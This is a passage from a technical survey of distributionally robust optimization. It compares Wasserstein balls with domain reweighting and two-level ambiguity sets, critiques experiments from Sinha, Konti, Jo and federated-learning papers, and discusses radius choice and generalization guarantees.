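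The term |w|√τ in the last formula looks like a penalty on the model's parameters. The same kind of term appears for any linear model whose loss changes at a limited rate. Suppose the prediction is w·x, with several inputs, and the loss is the absolute error |w·x − y|. The ground cost is a norm of the change in x, and again y cannot change. Moving x by a distance d raises the loss by at most d‖w‖_*, where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of w, defined as the largest change in w·x per unit of distance. The adversary can always achieve this by moving x in the steepest direction that increases the error. With a radius τ on the average distance, the worst-case loss is therefore exactly

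average absolute error + τ‖w‖_*.

If the ground cost is Euclidean distance, ‖w‖_* is the L2 norm of the parameters. If the ground cost is the largest change in any one input, ‖w‖_* is the sum of the absolute parameter values, which is the penalty used in the Lasso.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn and colleagues, gives the general version. For any loss with Lipschitz constant L, a ball of radius τ adds at most τL to the expected loss, with equality if the loss is convex and the data can move anywhere. Some losses, such as the logistic loss, approach their steepest slope only at a great distance. The adversary can then get arbitrarily close to the bound by moving a shrinking share of the weight farther and farther, but no single distribution attains it.

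A penalty on the L2 norm of the parameter vector w and the L2 penalty on domain weights account for different shifts. Suppose a linear model has an average absolute error of 0.5 on each of two domains and w has a norm of 100. An adversary that reweights the domains cannot raise the loss, but one that moves the inputs with a radius of 0.01 can raise it to 1.5. Now suppose that w = 0, so the model predicts zero for every input, and that its losses on the two domains are 0.1 and 0.9. Moving the inputs has no effect on the loss at any radius, but reweighting the domains can raise it to 0.9.

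A similar division holds for reweighting individual examples. A table of related statistical tasks in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) pairs optimal transport with norm regularisation and f-divergences with variance regularisation. Kuhn and colleagues prove that a small f-divergence ball adds to the average loss approximately the standard deviation of the losses times the square root of the radius. Protecting against reweighting therefore penalises differences in loss between existing examples, rather than the steep changes in loss around them that optimal transport penalises.

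The equivalence with a parameter norm is specific to linear models. In a deep network, an L2 penalty on all the parameters may reduce the network's sensitivity to its inputs, but it does not correspond to a particular Wasserstein ball. The strong L2 penalty that helped Group DRO in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments therefore does not by itself guarantee robustness to the shifts in any particular Wasserstein ball.

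### Gradient penalties in smooth models

For a nonlinear model, the slope of the loss differs between examples. Let g_i be the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at training example i. A small move of length t_i raises that example's loss by about g_i t_i. The order of the Wasserstein distance determines how the individual moves add up, and therefore how the adversary divides its budget.

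| Order | What the radius limits | Approximate extra loss per unit of radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average length of the moves | Largest g_i |
| 2 | Root-mean-square length | Root-mean-square of the g_i |
| Infinity | Length of the longest move | Average of the g_i |

At order 1, the adversary raises the loss most by concentrating on the training example where the loss is steepest. Li, Zhu and So (2023), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, state the resulting gradient penalty for neural networks and credit its asymptotic equivalence with Wasserstein DRO to Gao and colleagues. But an order-1 adversary may also move a tiny share of one example's weight a long way. If the loss is steep in a region far from all the training data, such a move can raise it by more than a penalty on gradients at the training examples accounts for.

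For order 2 and radius r, Kuhn and colleagues bound the extra loss by r times the root-mean-square gradient plus r²/2 times the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. In the one-dimensional example, the first term is 2|w|r√S and the second is w²r². Adding them to S gives (√S + |w|r)², so the bound is exact in this case. In a deep network, the gradient's Lipschitz constant may be very large and hard to compute, and the bound is then mainly useful as a reason to penalise gradients.

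### A fixed multiplier for neural networks

At ICLR 2018, Sinha and colleagues presented the method that made Wasserstein DRO practical for neural networks. They fixed λ and trained directly on the penalised worst-case loss of each example. At each iteration, the method draws a training example z and takes several gradient steps in z' to increase ℓ(z') − λc(z, z'). It then updates the network using the gradient of the loss at the altered example.

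The method works best when λ is large enough to make the penalised loss strongly concave in z', because the penalised loss then has a single peak that gradient ascent can find efficiently. Any λ above L is large enough if the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most L and the cost curves upwards at a rate of at least 1. In the one-dimensional example, the squared loss has a curvature of 2w² and the squared cost a curvature of 2, so the condition is 2λ > 2w², which is again λ > w².

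For a general network, the maximum may still be finite when λ is lower, but gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one. This is a particular concern for ReLU networks, whose activations have kinks. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst-case input of a ReLU network is NP-hard and recommend smooth activations such as ELUs instead.

The method also gives a certificate for a trained model. With high probability, the worst-case loss over all distributions within transport cost τ of the true data distribution is at most

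λτ + the average penalised worst-case loss on the training data + a sampling error.

The bound follows from weak duality and holds for every radius τ, even though training used only one λ. Apart from sampling error, it is tightest at the radius the adversary reached in training, which is the average transport cost of the altered examples.

For the single training example in the earlier table, λ = 8 gives a bound of 8τ + 2 before sampling error. The adversary moved x by 0.5, for a transport cost of 0.25. At τ = 0.25, both the bound and the true worst case are 4. At τ = 1, the bound is 10 and the worst case is 9. At τ = 0, the bound is 2, twice the ordinary loss.

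The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots of the certificate. In those plots, the rest of the bound is close to the measured worst-case test loss near the radius reached in training.

Their main experiment used the MNIST handwritten digits and a small convolutional network with ELUs. They set λ to about 0.37 (0.04 times the average length of an image vector), and the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They compared the result with ordinary training and with three existing kinds of adversarial training, for which they set the allowed perturbation to match the radius their own method had reached.

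All five networks classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly. Under attacks that changed each image through repeated gradient steps, every form of adversarial training did better than ordinary training, and Sinha and colleagues' method made the fewest errors. This held both for attacks that limited the Euclidean size of the change and for attacks that limited the largest change in any pixel, although they had trained their network only with the Euclidean cost. Their network also had much smaller gradients around the test images than the others, as expected from the gradient penalty.

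The method had an advantage only against small perturbations. Against large ones, it did worse than existing forms of adversarial training. Large perturbations require a low λ, for which the concavity argument no longer holds, so the method becomes a heuristic like the others. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

### Links to adversarial training

Standard adversarial training lets each input move by up to a fixed distance and trains on the worst result. This is Wasserstein DRO of infinite order. At finite orders, the examples share a budget, so the adversary can move some far and leave others unchanged.

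Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, work out the connection for squared loss. At any order from 2 to infinity, the worst-case loss is the average of (|r_i| + t_i‖w‖_*)², where r_i is the error on example i and t_i is the distance that the adversary moves it. Only the limit on the distances t_i depends on the order. At order 2, the adversary moves each example in proportion to its error, and the worst-case loss is

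(root-mean-square error + radius × ‖w‖_*)².

Minimising this is equivalent to the square-root Lasso when the ground cost is the largest change in any input.

Suppose two examples have errors of 1 and 3, and radius × ‖w‖_* is 1. The ordinary mean squared loss is 5. At infinite order, both errors grow by 1, to 2 and 4, for a loss of 10. At order 2, they grow by 0.45 and 1.34, for a loss of about 10.5. The order-2 adversary moves examples further when the model already predicts them badly, so the order-2 loss is more sensitive to outliers with wrong targets.

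Stefansson and colleagues also describe what happens at extreme radii. If the radius is small enough, a model with more parameters than examples still fits every training target exactly, including wrong ones, and Wasserstein DRO only selects the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖_*. A large enough radius makes w = 0 optimal, so the model ignores its inputs. Wasserstein DRO therefore prevents the model from memorising bad labels only if the radius is large enough to stop the perfect fit.

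Shafiee and colleagues computed two kinds of adversarial image for a classification task. The first was the worst case for a model that had already been trained. The second came from an equilibrium of the game, in which the adversary's distribution stays difficult even for a model trained on it. Images of the first kind could fool only the algorithm, while those of the second could also fool a human. A retrained model can easily classify an image that exploits a quirk of one model, so the equilibrium tends to contain images that lie between two classes.

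*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) studies how to train deep networks against shifts in the whole distribution, and recent work by Stefansson and colleagues provides efficient solvers for the linear case. The linear results are much sharper because they give the exact worst case. For deep networks, a guarantee still depends on smoothness constants or on solving a hard maximisation for each example.

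### New examples or new proportions

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn illustrate the limits of reweighting a sample with the case of a continuous true distribution. A Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample never contains such a distribution, whatever the ball's radius, because every distribution in the ball gives positive probability to each training example. A large enough Wasserstein ball does contain it.

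This objection is weaker for domain weights than for weights on individual examples. If the test distribution is a mixture of the underlying domain distributions, the finite sample only adds error to each measured domain loss.

The ground distance can also help exclude implausible shifts. Gao and Kleywegt consider a camera that loses some contrast, so the observed image has fewer very dark and very light pixels than the true one. They compare the observed histogram of grey levels with the true histogram and with the histogram of an image too dark to show much detail.

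| Distance from the observed histogram | True image | Much too dark |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| Wasserstein | 30.7 | 84.0 |

A KL ball large enough to include the true histogram also includes the dark one. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 50 includes the true histogram but not the dark one, because restoring the contrast moves pixels between nearby grey levels. There are only 256 grey levels, so the adversary chooses weights on a fixed list, as it does with domains. The example therefore also supports using optimal transport on domain weights, if distances between domains are as meaningful as those between shades of grey.

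Data-point transport handles changes in domain proportions poorly. In the earlier digit example, an order-1 ball needed a radius of 0.1 to include the blur but 8 to include the new domain mix. The table extends the comparison to higher orders, assuming that each blurred image moves a distance of 1 and each image that changes domain moves 20.

| Order of the Wasserstein distance | Blur a tenth of the images | Change the domain mix |
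|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 12.6 |
| Infinity | 1 | 20 |

A ball that includes the new mix also includes every distribution in which all the images move by the full radius. At infinite order, every handwritten digit could therefore turn into a house number. For a linear model with absolute loss, an order-1 radius of 8 would add 8‖w‖_* to the objective, which might push the parameters close to zero. The operator would then have protection against a simple change in proportions, but the model would hardly respond to its inputs.

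Methods that let the adversary both reweight domains and move data points need a separate limit for each kind of shift.

### The cost of changing a label

An example consists of an input x and a label y, and the ground cost has to cover both. Sinha and colleagues use

c((x, y), (x', y')) = c_x(x, x') if y' = y, and infinity otherwise,

where c_x is the cost of changing the input. Any plan that moves weight from one label to another then has infinite cost. Within a finite radius, all the weight that starts with a given label ends with the same label, so every distribution in the ball has exactly the same label proportions as the training data.

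If 10% of the training scans show a disease, the adversary can make those scans harder to read, but 10% will still show the disease. A clinic where the figure is 30% lies outside the ball at every radius. Domain weights can reproduce a 30% rate if the training hospitals differ enough. For example, if two hospitals have disease rates of 5% and 45%, a weight of 0.625 on the second gives 30%. That weighting also changes the mix of everything else that differs between the hospitals, including their scanners.

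A finite label cost allows the label proportions to change, but it also limits how confident the model should be. Suppose there are two labels, and changing one to the other costs κ while the input stays fixed. Let a be the log-odds that the model gives to the training label. Under cross-entropy loss, flipping the label raises the loss by a, so the adversary flips it whenever a exceeds λκ. The penalised worst-case loss is lowest at a = λκ, and greater confidence increases it. With λκ = 3, the best probability to give the training label is about 95%.

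This may help if some training labels are wrong, because it stops the model from becoming too certain of any of them. If the labels are reliable, it only makes the predictions less confident. An infinite cost removes the cap and lets the adversary alter only the inputs, which is the usual setting for adversarial training.

Infinite costs can also rule out other moves. Shafiee and colleagues use them to confine each example to a chosen set of destinations, and Sinha and colleagues suggest allowing changes only within a small region of an image. An infinite cost for moving between domains would fix the domain proportions, just as an infinite label cost fixes the label proportions. If the domains were hospitals, the adversary could still blur a hospital's scans but could not increase that hospital's weight.

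## Worst-case weights combined with transport within each domain

The digit recogniser's traffic could change to half house numbers at the same time as the photographs become blurred. Domain weights cannot reproduce the blur, and a Wasserstein ball around the training data needs a radius of about 8 to include the new mix. A two-level ambiguity set gives each change its own limit. It contains every distribution of the form

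p_1 Q_1 + … + p_K Q_K,

where p is any allowed set of domain weights and each Q_k lies within Wasserstein distance ε_k of the training data P_k from domain k. With free weights and a radius of 1 for house numbers, the set contains the new mix, the blur and both together.

The adversary's problem also splits into two levels. Changing Q_k affects only the loss on domain k, so the adversary can first maximise the loss on each domain within its ball of radius ε_k and then choose the weights. Let F_k be the maximum loss on domain k. The adversary then maximises p·F, and the earlier results on weight penalties still hold with F_k in place of f_k.

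Switching off either level gives a familiar method.

| Domain weights | Data within each domain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Fixed | Group DRO |
| Penalised or within a radius | Fixed | The L2 and OT methods for domain weights |
| Fixed | Can move | Wasserstein DRO with a separate budget for each domain |
| Free | Can move | Protection against both kinds of shift |

If all domains share one fixed multiplier and each domain's weight is proportional to its number of examples, the third row reduces to exactly the penalised objective of Sinha and colleagues, whose adversary already treats each example separately. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* cites earlier work that mixes Wasserstein balls with fixed weights, and lets the weights vary.

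The inner level changes the worst-case weights only if it raises some domain losses more than others. For a linear model with absolute loss, a radius of ε_k adds ε_k‖w‖_* to the loss on domain k, so equal radii leave the weights unchanged under both L2 and OT. Unequal radii can change the weights differently under the two penalties. In the three-domain example, A, B and C had losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose C has few examples and therefore a large radius, and the inner adversary raises the losses to 0.25, 0.55 and 1.15. At λ = 1, C's weight rises from 0.633 to 0.8 under the L2 penalty but stays at one third under the OT penalty, because C is still too far from the other two. Uncertainty about a small, isolated domain therefore increases its weight under L2 but may not under OT.

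### One ball around the whole mixture

An older approach uses a single Wasserstein ball for both kinds of shift. *On the Generalization of Wasserstein Robust Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2022) centres the ball on a fixed mixture of the clients' data. Its method, WAFL, also fixes the transport multiplier. Each client trains on altered versions of its own examples, and the server averages the resulting models.

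Nguyen and colleagues point out that a large enough ball covers every mixture of the clients. In the digit example, a test set containing only house numbers is 0.9 × 20 = 18 away from the training mix, so an order-1 ball needs a radius of 18. Centring the ball on an even mix reduces this to 10. Either ball also lets every image move by the full radius, whereas the two-level set covers all the mixtures without moving any image. The error term in WAFL's guarantee includes twice the radius times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so a ball this large weakens the guarantee.

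The single ball includes fewer unneeded distributions if an OT radius limits the weights. Let the ground cost between domains be the Wasserstein distance between their data, τ the radius on the weights, and ε the largest radius within a domain. By the mixture bound and the triangle inequality, the two-level set lies inside a single order-1 ball of radius τ + ε. If the weights are free, no ball this small contains the set unless the domains are close together.

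WAFL's experiments favour transport over reweighting, but their design explains much of the result. In one test, the researchers used gradient-based attacks to alter the images of 20% to 80% of the clients. WAFL was the most accurate method, two forms of adversarial training came closest, and two methods that only reweight clients did worse. Reweighting unaltered images cannot reproduce changes to their pixels, so the test provides little evidence about how the methods handle shifts in the client mix.

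A second experiment trained a logistic regression on two digit datasets and tested it on a third. DRFA, in the table below, is a reweighting method based on agnostic federated learning.

| Test accuracy (%) | Equal weights | DRFA | WAFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and SVHN to USPS | 58.7 | 61.6 | 65.6 |
| MNIST and USPS to SVHN | 14.9 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| USPS and SVHN to MNIST | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.1 |

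WAFL's weights minimised the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances from the sources to the target. This sum is linear in the weights, so unless sources tie for nearest, its minimum puts all the weight on the nearest one. WAFL therefore used data from the target to discard a source, which DRFA could not do. The gain may come from discarding that source and not from the transport adversary.

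### Group DRO from a different transport distance

A transport ball can reproduce Group DRO without a large radius if it is defined with a different distance. Chen and colleagues use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches two distributions so that distances between pairs of points in one are as close as possible to distances between the matched pairs in the other. It does not penalize moving mass from one point to another, so two distributions with the same internal shape are at distance zero wherever they lie.

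In November 2026, they proved that this gives Group DRO at radius zero if all groups have the same number of examples, n. The reference distribution is uniform over n points, each at distance 1 from every other. Among the training examples, the distance is 1 within a group and 2 between groups. At radius zero, the adversary can only choose distributions with exactly the reference shape, which put weight 1/n on each of n examples that are all at distance 1 from one another. Only a whole group satisfies this, so the adversary can choose any single group but no mixture of groups. Excluding mixtures doesn't change the worst-case loss, because a mixture never has a higher loss than its worst group.

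An ordinary Wasserstein ball of radius zero contains only the distribution at its centre. The Gromov–Wasserstein result shows how flexible the new framework is, but it offers no new way to use similarity between domains, because the metric encodes only group membership and every pair of different groups is equally far apart.

### Gradient ascent within each group

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, combine Sinha and colleagues' transport method with Group DRO. Each training iteration has three steps:

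1. Gradient ascent on the penalised loss alters every training example, with a fixed transport multiplier γ.
2. The average of these penalised losses in group k gives F_k. The algorithm multiplies the group's weight by exp(ηF_k), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one.
3. The network takes a gradient step on the weighted sum of the F_k.

The weights start at the groups' shares of the data, but no penalty pulls them back there.

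The experiment used the Adult census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Three racial categories and two income classes gave six groups, the smallest with 501 of the 47,621 people. Every level of education was equally common in the training data, while the test data kept the natural proportions. The table shows averages over ten runs of a small network.

| Method | Average accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
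|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.547 | 0.082 | 0.915 |
| Transport only, γ = 9 | 0.517 | 0.029 | 0.971 |
| Free weights only (Group DRO) | 0.695 | 0.561 | 0.257 |
| Both, γ = 0.0001 | 0.715 | 0.613 | 0.193 |

This design tests each level alone and both together. Free weights account for most of the improvement. Transport alone slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, which is plausible because it leaves the small groups with little influence on training. Adding transport to free weights raised worst-group accuracy by 5 points, but the spread across runs was 4 points for Group DRO and 6 for the combined method.

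The choice of γ raises doubt about what caused that gain. Konti and colleagues assume in their convergence proof that γ is larger than the smoothness constant of the loss, so that each example has a single worst alteration. The best value in practice was 0.0001, which puts almost no penalty on moving an example. At that value, the length of the search, which was 100 steps of size 0.05, limits how far the adversary can move an example.

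The results also barely depended on γ. For values between 0.0001 and 8, average accuracy stayed above 0.70 and worst-group accuracy above 0.58. If the transport cost is the squared distance and the gradient is constant along the path, an example moves 80,000 times as far at γ = 0.0001 as at γ = 8. Konti and colleagues consider this stability a practical strength because γ needs little tuning. But if transport within groups produces the gain, one would expect the distance moved to matter more.

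A large γ brings the method closer to Group DRO, as the paper says. A small γ does not bring it closer to ordinary Wasserstein DRO, as the paper also claims, because the weights still favour the worst group at every γ. The printed algorithm also applies gradient ascent to the whole example, including its income label, even though that label helps to define the group. An infinite transport cost for changing the label would keep it fixed.

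Another test varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. The two-level method's worst-group accuracy stayed between 0.60 and 0.63, while Group DRO's was around 0.40 to 0.45. This gap is much larger than in the first test but hard to interpret, because Group DRO had reached 0.56 on the natural mix. That mix presumably lies between the two extremes, so Group DRO should have scored about that high on at least one of the constructed mixes. Differences in the baseline's tuning or training may have contributed to the gap.

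### Larger balls for smaller groups

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, give small groups more protection. They begin with a radius on the group weights and one within each group. They then remark that the choice of distance between weights is not critical, because most reasonable distances are equivalent, and set the radius on the weights to infinity. The choice makes no difference when that radius is infinite. But equivalence only means that each distance is at most a constant multiple of the other, so the choice still matters at a finite radius, as the disc and the thin hexagon in the three-domain example showed.

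Within a group, every example may move by up to ε_g = ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. The distributions reachable this way form a Wasserstein ball of infinite order with radius ε_g. In the bird photographs, the smallest group has 56 training images and the largest has 3,498, so the smallest group's radius is about eight times the largest group's.

The distance is measured between the images' features (the outputs of the network's last hidden layer) rather than between the images themselves. The distance is set to infinity when the labels differ, so transport cannot change a label. The adversary can still change the label proportions through the group weights, because every group has only one label.

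Each training step samples a group and then an example from it, moves the example's features one gradient step to increase the loss, and projects the result back into the ball. It then adjusts the group weight with an exponential update and the network by gradient descent. Because the altered features may not correspond to any real image, Jo and colleagues prove that their training objective is an upper bound on the loss over the original ambiguity set.

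With two classes, this method amounts to demanding a larger margin from smaller groups. The final layer is linear, so the adversary can lower the score difference m between the correct and the wrong class by at most ε_g‖w‖, where w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The cross-entropy loss log(1 + exp(−m)) becomes

log(1 + exp(−(m − ε_g‖w‖))).

The formula also shows a weakness of measuring distance in learned features. Doubling all of a network's features and halving its last layer's weights leaves its predictions unchanged but halves the adversary's effect. The L2 penalty on the network's parameters may limit such rescaling, but the same ε can still allow different shifts in different networks.

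Jo and colleagues compared the method with Group DRO on three image benchmarks and then made the smallest group, or one of the smallest, differ between training and testing. In the digit benchmark, they rotated that group's test images by 90 degrees. Waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in testing.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Group DRO | Two-level method |
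|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, standard | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| Coloured digits, shifted | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Birds, standard | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Birds, shifted | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Faces, standard | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Faces, shifted | 59.8 | 72.1 |

The gains are at most 1.1 points on the standard benchmarks and between 2 and 12 points on the shifted ones. The result for faces is the most convincing, with spreads of 3.2 and 2.0 points over three runs, though average accuracy fell by about one point. For the shifted digits, Group DRO's scores varied by 8.2 points, more than the gain. The bird scores appear to improve under the shift only because the standard data contain three mislabelled species. With correct labels, the standard scores are 94.1% and 95.1%.

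Setting ε to zero turns the method into Group DRO, so varying ε alone isolates the effect of transport within groups. Jo and colleagues varied ε while holding the learning rate and parameter penalty fixed, and worst-group accuracy on the shifted bird and face data rose as ε increased from zero. These results are stronger evidence for transport within groups than the Adult results, where the amount of transport hardly mattered.

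It is unclear why the inner level helps. Nobody measured whether photographs of men with glasses lie within the allowed distance of the training features, and a 90-degree rotation may well move an image beyond that distance. The larger margin could help even if the shifted data lie outside every ball. The experiments also don't compare ε/√n_g with an equal radius for all groups. Sagawa and colleagues had already proposed adding a constant divided by √n_g to each group's loss, which favours small groups without altering any examples.

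### Limited weights and learned radii

*Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes*, by Jung, Lee and colleagues, also limits how far the group weights can move, using an f-divergence. A Wasserstein ball limits how far the data within each group can shift. The method is intended for groups that differ in how exposed they are to outside changes, such as a new policy, where a person's group is not available to the model at prediction time.

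The training objective alone cannot determine the radii of these sets. Enlarging a set never lowers the worst-case loss, so minimising that loss over the radii would shrink them all to zero. Jung and colleagues therefore choose the radii in a separate outer problem, using a derivative-free surrogate model. The inner algorithm alternates between updating the model, the group weights and the distributions within groups.

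With a chi-square divergence and a uniform prior, the outer level is again equivalent to an L2 limit. No f-divergence accounts for similarity between groups.

### Federated learning with client-specific balls

*Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (November 2026) applies the two-level set to federated learning with an algorithm called BiDRO-FedAvg. Each client has its own transport multiplier, and the client weights may take any value in the simplex.

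In each round, the server samples clients in proportion to their current weights. These clients take several local training steps on altered examples, and the server averages their models. It then sends an intermediate version of the model to a second, uniformly chosen set of clients, which report their penalised losses. The server uses these losses to take a gradient step on the client weights, then projects them back onto the simplex. Unlike an exponential update, this projected step lets a client whose weight has fallen to zero gain weight again.

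#### The coverage guarantee

The set protects the model only if it contains the data distribution at deployment. If that distribution is a mixture of the clients' true distributions, it is enough for every client's ball to contain that client's true distribution, since the set allows all weights. If client k's ball misses with probability at most β_k and the clients' samples are independent, the set contains the true mixture with probability at least

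(1 − β_1)(1 − β_2) … (1 − β_K).

With six clients and 95% confidence for each, this is only about 74%. A second bound helps when the clients are similar. If no two true distributions are more than δ apart, one sufficiently accurate client can cover all of them. Let β̄_k bound the probability that client k's data miss its true distribution by more than ε_k − δ. The coverage probability is then also at least

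1 − β̄_1 β̄_2 … β̄_K.

Even if each β̄_k is 0.5, six clients give more than 98%. The guarantee uses whichever bound is larger.

More data allow smaller Wasserstein balls, but the radius shrinks slowly. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* gives an explicit formula for the radius at a given confidence. With N examples of m numbers each, the radius is proportional to N^(−1/m) when m is more than twice the order of the Wasserstein distance. For m = 5 and order 2, halving the radius takes 32 times as many examples.

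The worst-case training loss can also be far above the true loss. If every ball covers its client and the loss is L-Lipschitz in the data, the difference is at most L(2r + δ), where r is the largest radius. More examples reduce r but not δ, which reflects real differences between clients.

#### The market-demand study

The experiment simulated six markets, from an emerging one to a volatile late-stage one. A linear model predicted demand from the market's maturity, price and advertising, although the true relation was nonlinear. The emerging market supplied 600 of the 1,000 training examples and the late-stage market only 25. At deployment, these two shares were swapped, so the late-stage market accounted for 60% of the data. Prices, advertising and maturity also drifted within five of the markets.

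The comparison included federated averaging (FedAvg), agnostic federated learning, DRFA and DRO-FL. The DRO-FL implementation combined worst-case weights with transport but used the same transport multiplier for every client. The table gives the average error over ten runs, first with every client taking part in every round and then with an equal number of communication rounds.

| Mean squared error at deployment | All clients take part | Equal number of rounds |
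|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.0352 | 0.0321 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 0.0148 | 0.0157 |
| DRFA | 0.0148 | 0.0146 |
| DRO-FL | 0.0142 | 0.0150 |
| BiDRO-FedAvg | 0.0136 | 0.0133 |

The first column gives the cleaner comparison, because in the second, BiDRO-FedAvg, DRFA and FedAvg take three training steps per round while the other two methods take one. With all clients taking part, free weights reduced the error by 0.0204 and adding transport within clients reduced it by another 0.0012, so about 94% of the improvement over FedAvg came from the weights. The spread across runs was about 0.002, which is larger than the effect of transport. However, every method used the same ten simulated datasets, so the differences between methods may vary less than that.

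BiDRO-FedAvg's advantage over DRO-FL does not show that client-specific multipliers are better in general. DRO-FL used a multiplier of 8 for every client, while BiDRO-FedAvg's multipliers averaged 7.3 and ranged from 9.6 for the emerging market to 5.6 for the late-stage market. BiDRO-FedAvg therefore had a stronger adversary on the late-stage market, which dominated deployment. A common multiplier of 5.6 might have done equally well.

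The researchers also varied each shift separately. BiDRO-FedAvg had the lowest error at every level of drift within the markets, even with no drift. Part of its benefit may therefore come from preventing overfitting to small samples rather than from protecting against drift.

When the mix of markets stayed the same as in training, FedAvg did best. BiDRO-FedAvg overtook all the other methods only once the mix had moved halfway to the reversed one, or 62.5% of the way when the methods ran for the same number of rounds. Training against an adversary that can choose the weights freely prepares the model for any mix, but the model performs worse when the mix changes little.

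### Where a weight penalty would help

That last result is an argument for limiting the weights, but BiDRO-FedAvg, Konti and colleagues' method and Jo and colleagues' method do not limit them. Experiments with these methods can show the value of transport within domains, but not whether L2 or OT is the better penalty on the weights, because none of the methods applies either penalty to the weights. Per-GDRO and Jian and Yang's *TPO* limit the weights, but neither accounts for similarity between groups.

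An OT limit on the weights would also tighten the bound on the worst-case loss. The δ in L(2r + δ) is there because the adversary may put all its weight on a client far from the true mix. If the true weights and the adversary's weights both lie within OT distance τ of the prior, with the Wasserstein distances between the clients' true distributions as ground costs, they are at most 2τ apart and the bound becomes L(2r + 2τ). If the most distant clients are 20 apart and τ is 1, the second term falls from 20L to 2L. If both sets of weights instead lie within L2 distance τ of the prior, 2τ√S replaces Lδ, where S is the sum of squared deviations of the clients' true losses from their average. This term depends on the model's losses rather than the distances between clients.

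The market-demand study would suit a comparison of the two penalties. Its six markets lie along a scale of maturity, so distances on that scale are natural ground costs, and the researchers already vary the mix in small steps. Adding an L2 or OT penalty centred on the training mix would change only the server's weight update.

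## Choosing the radius and the ground cost, and what the guarantees cover

The basic guarantee of Wasserstein DRO is that the worst-case training loss is an upper bound on the true loss if the ball contains the true distribution. The ball is centred on a random sample, so it contains the true distribution only with some probability. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that if this probability is at least 95%, the bound holds for every model at once with at least 95% probability. It therefore covers the model that training selects, however complex.

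### A ball that contains the true distribution

Suppose n examples lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The cube holds n smaller cubes with sides of length n^(−1/d), so a typical new point is about that far from the nearest example. Transport from the sample to the true distribution has to move mass about that far, so when d is greater than 2, the necessary radius shrinks only as n^(−1/d), and halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. Kuhn and colleagues give the precise result for distributions with thin tails and note that this rate is essentially the best possible.

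An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 60,000^(−1/784) is 0.986, so the full training set of 60,000 images reduces this factor by only 1.4% from its value for a single image. If the images effectively varied in only 10 dimensions, the factor would fall to 0.33, but halving that would take about 61 million images.

### Smaller balls that still bound the loss

The worst-case loss over a ball can bound the true loss even when the ball does not contain the true distribution. For a linear model with absolute loss, the worst-case loss over an order-1 ball of radius τ is the average training loss plus τ‖w‖_*. If the model is fixed in advance, its true loss rarely exceeds the training average by more than 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss across examples. A radius of 2σ/(‖w‖_*√n) is therefore usually large enough for the bound to hold, and it shrinks at the rate 1/√n in any dimension.

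This argument fails near w = 0, where the ball adds almost nothing to the average loss but that average still has sampling error. It also assumes a fixed model, although training chooses the model using the data.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2019), require the ball to contain only some distribution under which the truly best parameters are optimal, rather than the true distribution itself. When estimating a mean, the smallest change that gives the sample the correct mean is to shift every example by the same amount, so the distance is the error of the sample mean. With 10,000 examples of 100 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, that is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1, whereas the rate for containing the true distribution gives 10,000^(−1/100) = 0.91. The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound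 the error at any particular sample size, and it concerns the best parameters, not the loss of every model.

Rui Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives a guarantee that holds at a given sample size n. The guarantee allows a radius of about n^(−1/2) if the true distribution satisfies a transport inequality, for example that its squared order-2 Wasserstein distance to any other distribution is at most a constant times the KL divergence between them. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee remark in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* that this condition may be hard to verify in practice.

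The inequality can fail for data pooled from separate domains, even though it may hold within each one. Suppose half the images are handwriting and half are house numbers, with a distance D between the two groups and no images in between. Moving a share s of the mass from one group to the other gives a squared distance of about sD² but a KL divergence of only about 2s². The ratio of squared distance to KL divergence grows without limit as s shrinks, so no constant can bound it.

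*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024; ICLR 2025) proves a bound without such an inequality. If the radius exceeds α/√n for some constant α, then with high probability the worst-case training loss is at least the true loss for every model in the class, with no error term. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) had proved a similar bound under more restrictive conditions, including a squared Euclidean cost. The newer theorem allows other costs and covers networks with ReLU activations.

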